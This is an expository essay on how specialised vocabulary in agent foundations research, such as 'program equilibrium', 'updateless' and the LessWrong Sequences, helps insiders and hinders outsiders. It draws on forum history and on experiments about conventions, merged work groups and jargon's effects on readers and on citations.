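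Oesterheld ran into a similar difficulty with "robust", which he uses for equilibria that survive unimportant changes to a program, such as extra spaces. When he and his coauthors presented their work at a major AI conference, a game theorist found it strange that they had no formal definition of robustness. Oesterheld agrees that the idea is intuitive and that "robust program equilibrium", a phrase from the title of one of his papers, isn't a defined concept, unlike Nash equilibrium. The phrase looked like a technical term, so the game theorist reasonably expected a definition.

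Coined words can also mislead if they contain a familiar part. "Updateless" sounds as if the agent ignores evidence, but in an example from Dai's original post, the agent behaves as if it had learned. It predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. Its best policy is to give red a probability equal to the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, just as an agent that updated its beliefs after each draw would. The updateless agent makes the same predictions by choosing, in advance, the right response to every possible sequence of draws.

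### Looking for an idea under the wrong name

Renaming an idea does the most practical harm when someone searches for earlier work on it. LessWrong users had been discussing programs that cooperate by comparing code. They called this "quining cooperation", after "quine", the programmers' word for a program that prints its own text. Slepnev looked for academic papers on the idea and found none. Slepnev asked Patrick LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral researcher in mathematics, to search, and LaVictoire also found nothing.

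Slepnev later came across the literature by accident, when a search for papers about making decisions with limited computing time turned up a 2009 paper on program equilibrium by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Slepnev's 2012 LessWrong post, *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"*, listed three papers that overlapped with the community's work. Fortnow's paper also contained an idea similar to Benja Fallenstein's about how programs could coordinate their play. Slepnev called the discovery a "mini-crisis of faith" and admitted in the comments to not having used the right keywords.

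The group didn't know about Tennenholtz's general theorem or the papers that followed it, so they couldn't build on them. That was a bigger loss than the time wasted on rediscovering a program of a few lines, which probably wasn't much. Slepnev then searched for academic versions of several further results and found none, but he no longer trusted that this meant none existed.

An academic would have had the same trouble in reverse, since a search for "program equilibrium" would not have turned up posts about "quining cooperation". No academic seems to have described such a failed search, but this is weak evidence that it never happened, because people who find nothing usually have no reason to write about it. Slepnev learned only later, by luck, that his own search had failed.

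Academics have also missed one another's work on this subject. Oesterheld thinks somebody first proposed the setting in about 1984 and that others reinvented it around three times. Preston McAfee's 1984 paper was titled *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, and J. V. Howard's 1988 paper was titled *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Neither title would have helped somebody searching for programs that read each other's code. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge wrote in an early version of *Program Equilibrium* that Tennenholtz had introduced the concept in 2004. In the journal version, *Program equilibrium* (2011), they wrote that Howard had introduced it and Tennenholtz had formalized it further. All these people worked in universities and used ordinary academic language, so forum vocabulary can't be the only reason researchers repeat each other's work.

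Sometimes no choice of keywords would have helped. Several commenters on Dai's 2009 post discussed timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had not yet published. One reader asked what people who weren't Yudkowsky thought they were talking about. Dai had written the post partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish soon. A philosopher who wanted to compare the theory with Spohn's would have had almost nothing to read.

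One commenter on Slepnev's post suggested reading the background sections of promising papers to learn what academics call things, and Slepnev admitted to usually skipping them. Another thought that people mostly pick up the right keywords by spending time with a research group. Language models now offer an easier way, because people can describe an idea in their own words and ask what it is called, but this helps only those who suspect that the idea already has a name.

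Authors can make the search easier for others by using the established name where one exists. Two years after Slepnev's post, Barasz and colleagues put "Program Equilibrium" in their subtitle and credited McAfee, Howard, Ken Binmore and Tennenholtz. They still gave the old program that compares texts a new name, "CliqueBot", and Critch later called it "IsMeBot". The name "FairBot" was more justified, since the program was new. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses that name in an appendix on program equilibrium, along with the argument from Löb's theorem.

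## Does the research require having read the Sequences?

An academic who knows the textbook names for the field's ideas may still lack background that people on LessWrong take for granted. The site's moderators strongly encourage newcomers to read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays of 2006 to 2009. Agent foundations researchers looking for recruits recommend other preparation, but an academic who arrives through the forum could easily think they should read the essays first.

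### What the essays contain

The Sequences are mainly about how people reason badly and how they could do better. Many of the posts explain research on cognitive biases, the systematic mistakes in judgement that Kahneman and other psychologists documented. Others cover probability, evolution, quantum physics, free will, ethics and artificial intelligence. The original Sequences had about 700 posts, according to *New User's Guide to LessWrong*. The edited book of 2015 has about 400, and a selection called the Highlights has 50.

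In an introduction for newcomers, since superseded, LessWrong (2015) estimated that the Sequences take about 80 hours to read. One commenter on the site guessed that they run to half a million words, which would take about 33 hours at 250 words a minute, still most of a working week.

Only some of the essays bear on agent foundations. One discusses Newcomb's problem, and several explain how evidence should change probabilities. Others are about AI, such as *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, on why a machine that granted wishes literally would be dangerous. One defender of the essays, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Read The Sequences*, estimated that every second or third essay in the later part is quite directly about alignment. The essays on quantum physics have much less to do with alignment.

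The site's lead moderator, who wrote the current guide, gives three examples of ideas that people on LessWrong expect others to know. "Conservation of expected evidence" is a rule of probability. If H is a hypothesis and E is a possible observation, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has an infection, and a 40% chance that a test will come back positive. A positive result would raise the 30% to 60%, and a negative one would lower it to 10%. The doctor's average estimate after the test is therefore 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, the same as before the test. It would be inconsistent to expect a test to make you more confident on average. Any statistician knows this, though probably not by the Sequences' name for it, "conservation of expected evidence".

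The second idea, "making beliefs pay rent", is that a belief should tell people what they can expect to observe. Yudkowsky traced it to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The third, "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers", comes from evolutionary theory. Animals have habits that helped their ancestors reproduce, but they don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible. A biologist would recognise this too, and a logician who didn't could learn it in a few minutes.

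### "Read the Sequences"

In 2012 a LessWrong user complained that the site wasn't exclusive enough. The user thought most of the poor discussion came from people who hadn't read the relevant essays and repeated mistakes the essays had already addressed, and that correcting them took time away from new problems. Some critics had read everything and still had intelligent objections, but the user found it hard to tell them from the newcomers. The user ignored both groups and admitted to missing a lot of good material. The user wanted everyone to insist more firmly on the reading, perhaps with a separate, more welcoming place for the public.

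The complaint used the word "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet. According to LessWrong's *Phyg*, some users disguised the word this way because they worried that discussing cults would make the site rank highly in Google searches for "cult". Outsiders had to decode the word to follow the argument about whether the site was too closed to them.

One commenter had spent many years on internet forums and had never seen another that required members to read a huge body of work by another member and relate their posts to it. Even a mailing list for followers of the novelist Ayn Rand didn't require people to read all of her work before taking part. Another commenter replied that people now seldom answered arguments with "read the sequences", and suggested linking to the specific essay that dealt with the point. That would cut the reading from weeks to minutes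 and let the newcomer check whether the essay really answered them.

The commenter with the long forum experience had also spent years discussing the philosopher Max Stirner, and considered writing a LessWrong article on Stirner's view of ethics. The article would have had to engage with Yudkowsky's essays on ethics, which the commenter found unconvincing and too tedious to refute point by point, and it never appeared. This is one person, apparently not an academic, and the subject was ethics, not agent foundations. But it is direct evidence that the expected reading kept a knowledgeable person from contributing, while much of the other evidence on this question only guesses at how outsiders might feel.

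The official advice has softened since then. The 2015 introduction compared joining LessWrong to moving to a country one had never heard of, and warned of "hundreds and hundreds of vocabulary words". A draft of the current guide, *[Feedback please] New User’s Guide to LessWrong*, called the Sequences the site's "foundational cultural/values document". One reader objected that the draft sounded like an audition for a prestigious club, and that new users needed a way to take part without hours or days of preparation. Another thought a demanding requirement would filter people out, and that this was good on balance.

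The final version drops the phrase about a foundational document. Its author still strongly encourages people to read the Sequences, but tells them they don't need to know every idea discussed on the site. The reader who had complained about the audition thought this version was much better.

Newcomers still have to satisfy the moderators, who review each new user's first post or comment. According to *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, they are more likely to accept it if it responds to earlier discussions and shows an understanding of the site's basic ideas about reasoning, or at least doesn't contradict them. They have particularly high standards for new users who write about AI, such as a mathematician with a new result about AI agents, and may reject a post if its author doesn't seem to have tried to understand the site's culture.

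The guide compares the expected reading to knowing calculus at a mathematics conference. But every mathematician has learned calculus, and anyone can learn it from any of hundreds of textbooks. Almost nobody outside the community has studied the Sequences, and no university course requires them. The recommended reading also includes *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction. Harry Potter was among the things that puzzled academics before MIRI set up a separate forum in 2015.

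Many active LessWrong members haven't read all of the Sequences either. The community has surveyed itself irregularly since 2009, and LessWrong's *Surveys* dates the 2024 results to March 2025.

| Survey | Respondents | Had read nearly all the Sequences | Had read about three quarters or more | Had never looked at them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 23% | 39% | 8% |
| 2023 | 558 | 38% | 49% | 9% |
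| 2024 | 279 | 41% | 55% | 10% |

The rising percentages don't show that the essays are becoming more popular, because the number of respondents who had read nearly all of them fell from 253 to 111, and the people who still fill in the survey are probably unusually committed. In 2024, 27% of respondents had written a post that moderators put on the front page, and the organiser refused to believe this was typical of the site's users. Even among that year's respondents, 45% had read less than about three quarters of the Sequences. In 2011, more respondents had been around since Yudkowsky was still writing the essays (302) than had read nearly all of them.

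The survey can't show how many academics saw the reading list and left. Only eight of the 275 people who gave their occupation in 2024 taught at a university, and the survey doesn't separate agent foundations researchers from other respondents.

### What the technical work needs

A reader needs some logic and Löb's theorem to check the proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy. Functional decision theory requires expected utility, causal diagrams and the two older theories it competes with. Logical induction requires probability theory and a good deal of computability theory. University courses and textbooks teach all of this, so a reader can learn it without the Sequences.

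People who recruit for the field also seem to think that researchers don't need to have read the Sequences. When announcing Resolution's new team, Gillen suggested reading *Embedded Agency* and MIRI's technical papers, but not the Sequences. Gillen also thinks curiosity is a good reason to do the research. A logician could therefore join without first accepting Yudkowsky's whole worldview.

Readers who already know the Sequences may not notice how much *Embedded Agency* depends on them for its motivation, so the team's reading list could omit background that outsiders need. In the discussion of *Read The Sequences*, the defender of the essays called them by far the best long thing to read for anyone who wants to start working on alignment. This person said that most of their alignment conversations with people who had arrived in the previous five years consisted of summarising the essays,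 which had become annoying.

Those conversations are fairly good evidence that newcomers lack something the essays contain. They are also evidence that people can learn it in conversation. Another commenter preferred newer introductions to AI risk, by writers such as Richard Ngo and Joe Carlsmith. The defender replied that nothing else was really like a textbook, but agreed that MIRI's papers were probably the best source on decision theory, which was the subject closest to agent foundations in the discussion.

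One user who answered *What standalone LessWrong posts would you recommend to most* had not started with the Sequences, though they called "read the sequences" a common refrain. They advised newcomers to pick one writer they liked. This user liked John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory.

Agent foundations research does not logically require having read the Sequences, which are one of several ways to learn why people worried about AI want a theory of agents. They are much closer to a cultural prerequisite for LessWrong, where members use the essays' ideas without explaining them and moderators expect newcomers to know the basics. An academic could probably work with Gillen's team without reading them, but would find it harder to discuss the same theorems on the forum.

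### Muehlhauser's references and Yudkowsky's objection

Academics would have an easier time with the Sequences if they could see how the essays relate to work they already know. In *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (September 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, matched the essays topic by topic with academic books and papers. He thought Yudkowsky's sparse citations made LessWrong's views look more parochial, and the essays more original, than they were. The sparse citations also made related research hard to find.

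Some of the matches were obvious, such as Yudkowsky's posts on evolution, which mostly cover what any good textbook does. Others were less obvious. In his essays on free will, Yudkowsky arrives at what philosophers call compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. His theory of ethics has much in common with those of Frank Jackson and Peter Railton, and Muehlhauser pointed out that it therefore faces some of the same criticisms. Muehlhauser also listed work that Yudkowsky probably hadn't known about, including Spohn's decision theory.

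Yudkowsky objected strongly. He agreed that the essays on evolution and biases reported standard science, but thought Muehlhauser had greatly exaggerated how much of the philosophy already existed. He argued that philosophers have defended so many positions that one can find a conclusion resembling almost anything, and that most of the substance is in the reasons for a conclusion, its exact form and what people then do with it. He was annoyed that a longtime LessWrong user had already tweeted that the Sequences were mostly not original.

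Muehlhauser answered that he had never claimed the arguments were the same, and added a note that most of the content was probably original. He defended the references from experience. People often told him that LessWrong's ideas were strange and parochial. After he named mainstream work behind about five of them in a row, they seemed embarrassed and asked him to email them something to read. Citing academic work had also directly benefited agent foundations in a case he mentioned. Benja Fallenstein had written a post on updateless decision theory that Yudkowsky praised as original research, and had said that the idea fell into place after reading a paper on logical uncertainty that Muehlhauser had linked to elsewhere.

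In 2014, Yudkowsky estimated that 60% of the Sequences was standard, 25% was available elsewhere to anyone who looked hard, and 15% was original. He added that the lively tone might have led people to think more of it was new, although in 2012 he had said he had yet to meet anyone who overestimated its originality. He also counted the choice and arrangement of the ideas as original, which is reasonable, since a good textbook can be original in the same way.

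A philosopher would probably find Muehlhauser's approach more welcoming. Somebody who knows Railton's theory could start from the known objections to it and ask whether Yudkowsky avoids them. The risk is that they see Muehlhauser's list, decide there is nothing new and stop reading. One person who had never read the Sequences said Muehlhauser's post made them much less likely to start them.

Yudkowsky's objection is sound as scholarship, since two theories can reach similar conclusions without being the same. But academics expect the author of a new theory to explain how it differs from existing ones. Yudkowsky thought his essays on ethics had basically failed to explain his theory, and said he knew of no version in more academic language. Even Muehlhauser wasn't sure he had understood it. A philosopher who suspected that it was Railton's theory under another name would have had no text that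 could settle the question.

Better references might not have changed the impression of arrogance. One commenter argued that LessWrong seemed parochial because of its "high handed smack-talk", the habit of treating disputed philosophical questions as obvious. Only a slender majority of the philosophers in a survey accepted compatibilism, yet people on the site considered the question closed and had hardly discussed the objections.

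Another user replied that the answer was obvious and that many of those philosophers also took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so their opinion shouldn't count for much. When asked for a better test than the majority of informed opinion, this user proposed majority opinion among informed people who have an IQ above 130 and take only one box. That test would exclude every philosopher who takes both boxes on the basis of causal decision theory, and these philosophers know the arguments against functional decision theory best.

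### Habits that textbooks don't collect

Some defenders of the Sequences accept that most of the facts in them are available elsewhere, but value the habits of thought the essays teach. *Read The Sequences* describes several, such as noticing when a smooth argument doesn't fit what one would expect to see, or asking whether the reason one gives for rejecting an idea is the real one. Its author led a discussion group on effective altruism and, when participants raised unfamiliar criticisms, would quickly come up with a convincing reply and feel very rational. The Sequences made it easier for the author to recognise this as rationalisation.

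This could be useful in agent foundations, where researchers have few experiments to check their ideas against and can easily convince themselves that a favourite definition is right. One commenter suggested about a dozen replacements for the essays, including a probability textbook and Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The defender of the Sequences, who had read most of the list, thought it covered less than half of the essays' ideas.

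Academics can answer that their training already teaches many of the same habits. Mathematicians learn to look for the step where a proof fails, and philosophers learn to state an opponent's view before attacking it. *Read The Sequences* admits that its author's friends who were well read in philosophy and economics already knew many of the ideas that had seemed new to the author.

Some trained readers also think the essays set a bad example. A physicist in the discussion found the writing about science shallow, overconfident and often wrong. A philosophy student had admired the philosophical essays as a teenager, but later saw how little they engaged with good criticisms and that Yudkowsky's "Requiredism" was just compatibilism. A reader who finds mistakes in their own subject has less reason to trust the author on an unfamiliar one.

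Neither side offered much evidence that its training works. The 2024 survey included a small test of one habit, avoiding the conjunction fallacy, which is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. The organiser asked roughly half the respondents for two separate probabilities, one about Donald Trump's tariffs and one about government cuts by DOGE, the cost-cutting office in his administration. The other half gave a single probability for both together. The averages were 36.4% for the tariffs, 23.1% for the cuts and 25.9% for both, so the combination was rated slightly more likely than the cuts alone. With only about 100 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. But nearly two thirds of the respondents had read at least half of the Sequences, which discuss this mistake, and the averages don't show that they avoided it. The survey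 had no comparison group of academics, who might have done no better.

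## What experiments show about specialised terms inside and outside a group

Defenders of the field's vocabulary say that shared terms save insiders time, and critics say that unfamiliar terms drive outsiders away. Psychologists and economists have measured versions of both effects, mostly in students and members of the public. None of the participants were learning agent foundations, but the results give a rough idea of how large the effects can be.

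### How pairs shorten a description

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) asked eight pairs of Stanford undergraduates to arrange 12 abstract shapes. An opaque screen separated the partners, but they could talk as much as they liked. One partner, the director, had the shapes in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put an identical set in the same order. Each pair did this six times with the same shapes in new orders, and all six rounds took about 25 minutes.

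Directors used an average of 41 words per shape in the first round and only eight in the sixth. One director first described a shape as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater". The number of times a director had to speak about each shape fell from 3.7 to about one. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think the partners work out each name together. The director offers a description, and the matcher accepts it, asks for more or suggests something else. Once they agree on a description, they can reuse and shorten it. Matchers asked for more detail on 36% of the shapes in the first round and 3% in the last.

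In the first round, descriptions got easier as fewer shapes remained, and directors used about 4.6 fewer words with each successive shape. By the sixth round, the names worked whatever else was on the table, and directors used only 0.4 fewer words with each successive shape, although the number of remaining shapes shrank just as fast.

Boredom doesn't explain the shortening either. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), pairs described five shapes in every round and another five only once each. They shortened their descriptions of the repeated shapes much more than those of the other five, which they wouldn't have done if they had simply been tired. As the title indicates, the conventions they had agreed on also helped with shapes they hadn't yet discussed. Someone defending the vocabulary of agent foundations could likewise hope that terms invented for one problem will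 help people talk about the next. *From partners to populations* (2021), a review and model of how such conventions form, calls the drop in message length the best-known result of this kind of experiment.

Shared terms can evidently make people much faster, but whether they also keep people accurate depends on feedback, which the experimenters supplied. Pairs put only 2% of the shapes in the wrong place, but after every round they found out which ones they had got wrong. If "the ice skater" had meant different shapes to the two partners, they would have learned this within minutes. Researchers who share a loosely defined term such as "sharp left turn" get no such correction and may never discover that they mean different things.

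Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also mention an earlier finding by Krauss and Weinheimer that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back. The five members of Resolution's team can interrupt one another, but readers of a forum post can comment only after the author has finished writing it, and those who find it years later may get no answer. The experiments therefore support coining terms in conversation more strongly than using them in posts.

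### What happens when somebody joins

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, used a similar task to study what happens when people with different private languages have to work together. They wanted to know why so many company mergers fail, so they called each pair of students a "firm". Everyone had the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, a "manager" described eight of them in a set order and an "employee" had to pick them out. The partners took turns as manager and earned more money the faster they finished.

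The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the 20th. One pair began with a long description of three people looking at charts on two computers and ended up calling the picture "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching". Two students named another picture "Uday Rao" because somebody in it looked like a professor who taught them both.

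Weber and Camerer then merged the firms. For ten more rounds, one manager described the pictures to a familiar partner and a newcomer from another pair at the same time. The newcomer knew all the pictures but had learned different names for them. The newcomer who joined the pair with the "Uday Rao" picture had never heard of Rao, so the manager had to find another description while the familiar partner waited.

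| Round after the merger | Familiar partner | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 114 seconds | 146 seconds |
| Second | 111 seconds | 143 seconds |
| Third | 119 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Fourth | 79 seconds | 80 seconds |

The familiar partner lost nearly as much time as the newcomer. All 11 merged groups were slower in the first five rounds after the merger than in the last five before it, with the average time rising from 52 seconds to 111. The average then fell to 61 seconds in the last five rounds of the experiment. Five other groups had three members from the beginning and were as fast as the pairs, so the extra person didn't cause the slowdown.

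These results are fairly favourable to private languages. The merged groups took about 340 seconds longer over all ten rounds than they would have at their earlier pace. By the end of the first part, the pairs were finishing each round about 200 seconds faster than at the start, so two rounds at that speed would make up for the whole delay. Even straight after the merger, the groups were faster than beginners.

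But the experimenters paid the newcomers to stay, and they had already spent 20 rounds with the pictures. A decision theorist who reads about functional decision theory is in roughly the same position, because they already know Newcomb's problem and only some of the names are new. A mathematician who has never thought about Newcomb's problem has to learn the problem as well as the names, and can stop reading whenever they like.

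The participants also underestimated how much the merger would slow them down. Before it, they guessed that the new group would take an average of 69 seconds per round, but it took 86. Of the 43 guesses, 33 were too optimistic, although everybody had seen the full record of both firms' times, including the slow early rounds. People who use their group's jargon all day may underestimate even more how hard it is for outsiders, because they had their own early difficulties with it years ago.

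People partly blamed each other for the trouble. Employees who had changed firms rated their old partner's ability at the task at an average of 6.7 on a nine-point scale, and their new manager's at 4.8. The familiar partners rated the newcomer lower than the manager, even though they recognised that the newcomer had the harder job. In one group, the manager identified a picture by its coffee mugs and the newcomer identified it by a cupboard at the back. The newcomer had found the right picture and only wanted to check that it had a cupboard, but the annoyed manager told her to just look for the mugs.

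Academics and LessWrong users could easily misjudge each other in the same way. After a misunderstanding like the one over "framework" in the CIRL argument, each side might naturally conclude that the other wasn't very good.

A couple of participants asked Weber and Camerer for a few minutes to talk before the merged rounds began. The experiment didn't allow this, though it seems like an obvious thing to try. A management consultant suggested starting the merged group on a new task, where neither side could rely on its old language. The proposal that junior alignment researchers work as assistants to academic experts would do something like this if they chose a problem new to both.

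### A model of private and shared codes

Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, worked out what vocabulary a group should use if its members can learn only a limited number of words. In their example, a salesman hears a customer's problem and describes it to an engineer in a single word. The word covers several problems, so the engineer has to search among them for the right one.

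A code divides all the possible problems into K sets, with a word for each. If word k covers nₖ problems and the salesman uses it with probability pₖ, the engineer's average search cost is

D = p₁ × d(n₁) + p₂ × d(n₂) + … + p_K × d(n_K)

where d(n) is the cost of searching among n problems, which rises with n. The best code has narrow words for common problems and broad words for rare ones. A group that argues about Löb's theorem every couple of weeks needs precise terms for its variations, while most other people can get by with "logic".

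The trouble is that a code fitted to one group's problems suits another group badly. Here is an invented example. There are four possible problems, people can learn only two words, and searching takes a minute for each problem that a word covers. Group A gets problem 1 in 70% of cases and each of the others in 10%. Its best code has one word for problem 1 and another for everything else, which costs

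0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 minutes

Group B gets problem 4 in 70% of cases and each of the others in 10%. If it used A's code, it would nearly always have to use the broad word:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 minutes

If the groups are equally busy and have to share a code, they do best with two words that cover two problems each.

| | Cost to group A | Cost to group B |
|---|---|---|
| A's code | 1.6 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
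| B's code | 2.8 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Shared code | 2.0 minutes | 2.0 minutes |

The shared code is slower for each group than its own, so it's worth having only if the groups gain something by cooperating. Suppose solving a problem is worth ten minutes. With separate codes the groups gain 8.4 minutes per problem, and with a shared code they gain 8. The shared code is therefore worthwhile if cooperation lets them solve at least 5% more problems, because 8.4 ÷ 8 = 1.05. In general, Crémer and colleagues find that a shared code becomes more attractive when the two groups' problems are more alike, cooperation brings larger gains, and imprecise words cause less delay.

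The groups can also keep their own codes and hire a translator who knows both. This makes sense when a shared code would be too vague but cooperation is still valuable, provided the translator isn't too expensive. Byrnes acted as his own translator when he wrote for neuroscientists in their terms. In agent foundations, the translator would probably be someone like Levinstein, the philosopher who wrote about functional decision theory with Soares.

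In the model, partly overlapping vocabularies are never the best choice, because someone who has to understand both groups would have to divide the limited number of words they can learn between two vocabularies and would learn only part of each. Crémer and colleagues admit that this result is too strong, because it assumes a fixed limit on how many words anyone can learn. A mathematician can learn another 20 terms if there's a good reason to, and agent foundations already shares much of its vocabulary with logic and decision theory. The model also assumes that a firm can choose its vocabulary, whereas nobody designed LessWrong's.

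More seriously, the model leaves out misunderstanding, because it assumes everybody knows exactly what each word covers. Crémer and colleagues open their paper with a case where that assumption was false. In 1994, US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq and killed everyone on board. Among other failures of communication, the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and the Army pilots didn't, so the two services understood the same rules differently. If the word had been unfamiliar, somebody would at least have asked what it meant. Agent foundations researchers run the same risk when they use "rational" or "agent" in a special sense, though much less is at stake in any single conversation.

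Crémer and colleagues also describe how the Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts, replaced several private languages with a shared one. Scientists and engineers from different groups there couldn't understand one another, so in 2002 and 2003 the institute adopted a common vocabulary based on statistical process control, a set of methods for keeping production reliable. It borrowed this vocabulary from an existing discipline instead of inventing one. Coordination improved, and managers spent less time on it. This is one case, known from an interview with a director at the institute.

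### What jargon does to ordinary readers

Readers can walk away, unlike the participants in the merger experiment or the engineers in the model. Hillary Shulman, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, and several colleagues asked 650 American adults to read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Half read versions with ten technical terms in three sentences, and the others read versions with plain phrases in their place. For example, the technical version had "motion scaling and tremor reduction" where the plain version described a robot's movements becoming "more precise and less shaky".

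The team published two papers on the same participants. The first, *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019), compared how easy people found the reading with and without jargon. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.27 without jargon and 4.57 with it. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for such a small change to a text.

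People who found the paragraphs harder were more inclined to argue with them, saw the technologies as riskier and supported them less. But the changes that Bullock and colleagues could trace to jargon were small, at 0.21 points for resistance to the message, 0.11 for risk and 0.08 for support on seven-point scales. They acknowledged that they couldn't tell from their data which of these attitudes caused which.

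The second paper, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020), found that readers of jargon identified less with the science community, and that this in turn affected how much interest and understanding they reported. These readers were more likely to say they weren't good at science or weren't qualified to discuss it, according to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020). Shulman thinks difficult words signal to readers that they don't belong.

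It's hard to say how much of this applies to a professor of logic. Shulman herself said that jargon is appropriate for scientific audiences. Mathematicians meet unfamiliar terms all the time and are unlikely to decide that they are bad at mathematics. They might instead decide that the author is bad at it, or that the text is for some other group. Feeling that the text is for someone else is close to the reaction Shulman describes, and the reader of Riedel and MacKinlay's journal announcement thought other academics might feel that way too.

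Olivia Bullock later helped run a similar experiment on office jargon, with more than 1,000 participants. In *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency, Self-Efficacy, and Information Seeking* (2025), she and her colleagues found that the jargon made messages harder to process, lowered people's confidence, and made them less willing to ask for information or share it. Older workers had more trouble with the jargon than younger ones but were more likely to intend to ask what it meant, according to the University of Florida's *Workplace jargon hurts employee morale, collaboration, study finds*.

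If researchers behave the same way, an experienced academic confused by a post may email the author, while a doctoral student may say nothing and leave. Authors would then hear mostly from the people who could cope. Young researchers also have a reason to use jargon. In an article by Chris Woolston, Shulman said that graduate students often use technical language to show they belong.

Plain language could lead readers to overestimate how well they understand a subject and stop consulting experts. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* describes a survey of 1,192 people that looked for such side effects and didn't find them. Readers of the plainer text also thought better of the author's honesty and good will. This is mildly reassuring for authors who worry that plain writing will look amateurish, though the evidence again concerns the general public.

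### When jargon makes a bad explanation look better

Technical terms can also attract readers for the wrong reason. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. In some, participants read circular explanations, which only restated what they were supposed to explain. One was about why some candy gives off light when crushed. The plain version more or less said that crushing the candy can produce light. The version with jargon added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light comes out as electromagnetic waves.

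People found the circular explanations more satisfying when jargon was added, by 0.68 points on the rating scale. They didn't find these explanations easier to understand, and they found them harder to understand when jargon replaced plain words. Cruz and Lombrozo think readers notice a gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. In support of this, the effect persisted with made-up words such as "dryholysis", which couldn't have given readers any information.

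When an explanation already covered each step between cause and effect, however, adding jargon made no clear difference to how satisfying people found it, and replacing plain words with jargon made it less satisfying. This suggests that, at least with lay readers, jargon mainly helps researchers whose arguments have gaps.

IanWS similarly worried that notation and special terms in agent foundations make vague ideas feel rigorous. The experiments make this worry more plausible, but they don't show that it's true of any particular theory. A mathematician can look up the definition of "logical inductor" and check it, which participants couldn't do with "charged leptons". But mathematicians also read outside their speciality, and newcomers to LessWrong may accept a term on trust because everybody else seems to understand it.

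Cruz and Lombrozo also found a way to reduce the appeal of jargon. When they asked people to write their own explanation of the phenomenon, satisfaction with circular explanations containing jargon fell by 0.42 points. Trying to answer a follow-up question had a similar effect. Before publishing, forum writers could try to explain the idea without the term and see whether anything is missing.

### Citations

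In *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) studied 21,486 articles about caves and found that those with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract had fewer citations. The readers in this case were trained researchers. Caves attract zoologists, geologists, anthropologists and others, each with their own terms, as the news site Firstpost explained. Agent foundations has a similar mixture of potential readers.

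According to Science's *Want other scientists to cite you?* (2021), citations dropped steeply once jargon made up 1% or more of the abstract (two words in a 200-word abstract), after allowing for the paper's age. The pattern was the same in specialist cave journals and in journals that cover many subjects, which is slightly surprising because readers of a cave journal should know more of the terms.

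Daily Nous reported the result to philosophers in *Jargon & Citation in Philosophy* (2021). It may not apply to them, and jargon may not even have caused the difference among cave papers. An article on the mouthparts of one kind of cave beetle will contain unusual words and interest few people however it is written. To separate the effect of jargon from that of a narrow topic, somebody would have to give the same paper two abstracts, one with jargon and one without, and see which attracts more readers.

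Other citation studies disagree about what helps. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* compared features of abstracts with citations in several disciplines. Half of the usual advice, including to be brief and clear, was associated with significantly fewer citations. Longer abstracts might be cited more because they contain more of the words people search for. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide for authors, reports that papers with more common terms in their abstracts tend to have more citations. It recommends using terms that already appear in related papers so that searches can find the new paper.

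The advice about searching is probably the most useful part of this literature for agent foundations. It applies however readers feel about jargon, because they can't react to a paper they never find. Slepnev, for example, failed to find the papers on program equilibrium because he had the wrong keywords. Martínez and Mammola recommend keeping jargon out of titles and abstracts and using it only where it's unavoidable. An author can do this without changing the technical argument.

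### A sum with invented numbers

None of these studies puts the benefit to insiders and the cost to outsiders on the same scale. The following sum does, with invented numbers. Suppose a term saves two minutes each time somebody uses it, and people use it 500 times. Forty newcomers each need 15 minutes to learn it. The net saving is

500 × 2 − 40 × 15 = 1,000 − 600 = 400 minutes

or a little under seven hours. Now suppose that one of the 40 sees the term and leaves. If that person would have done more than 400 minutes of useful work, the field would have been better off without the term. Anybody who joined properly would pass that mark in their first week. But most people who read a post about decision theory were never going to work on it, and losing one of them costs the field almost nothing. The result therefore depends much less on how many newcomers leave than on which ones.

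Suppose one of the 40 is a logician who would have spent 200 hours, or 12,000 minutes, on the field's problems. The term loses as much time as it saves if it raises the chance that this logician leaves by 400 ÷ 12,000, or one in 30. An experiment could hardly detect so small a change. If about half of all logicians would leave anyway, roughly 3,600 would have to read each version of the text, by a standard calculation. Agent foundations researchers will have to decide about individual terms without that kind of evidence.

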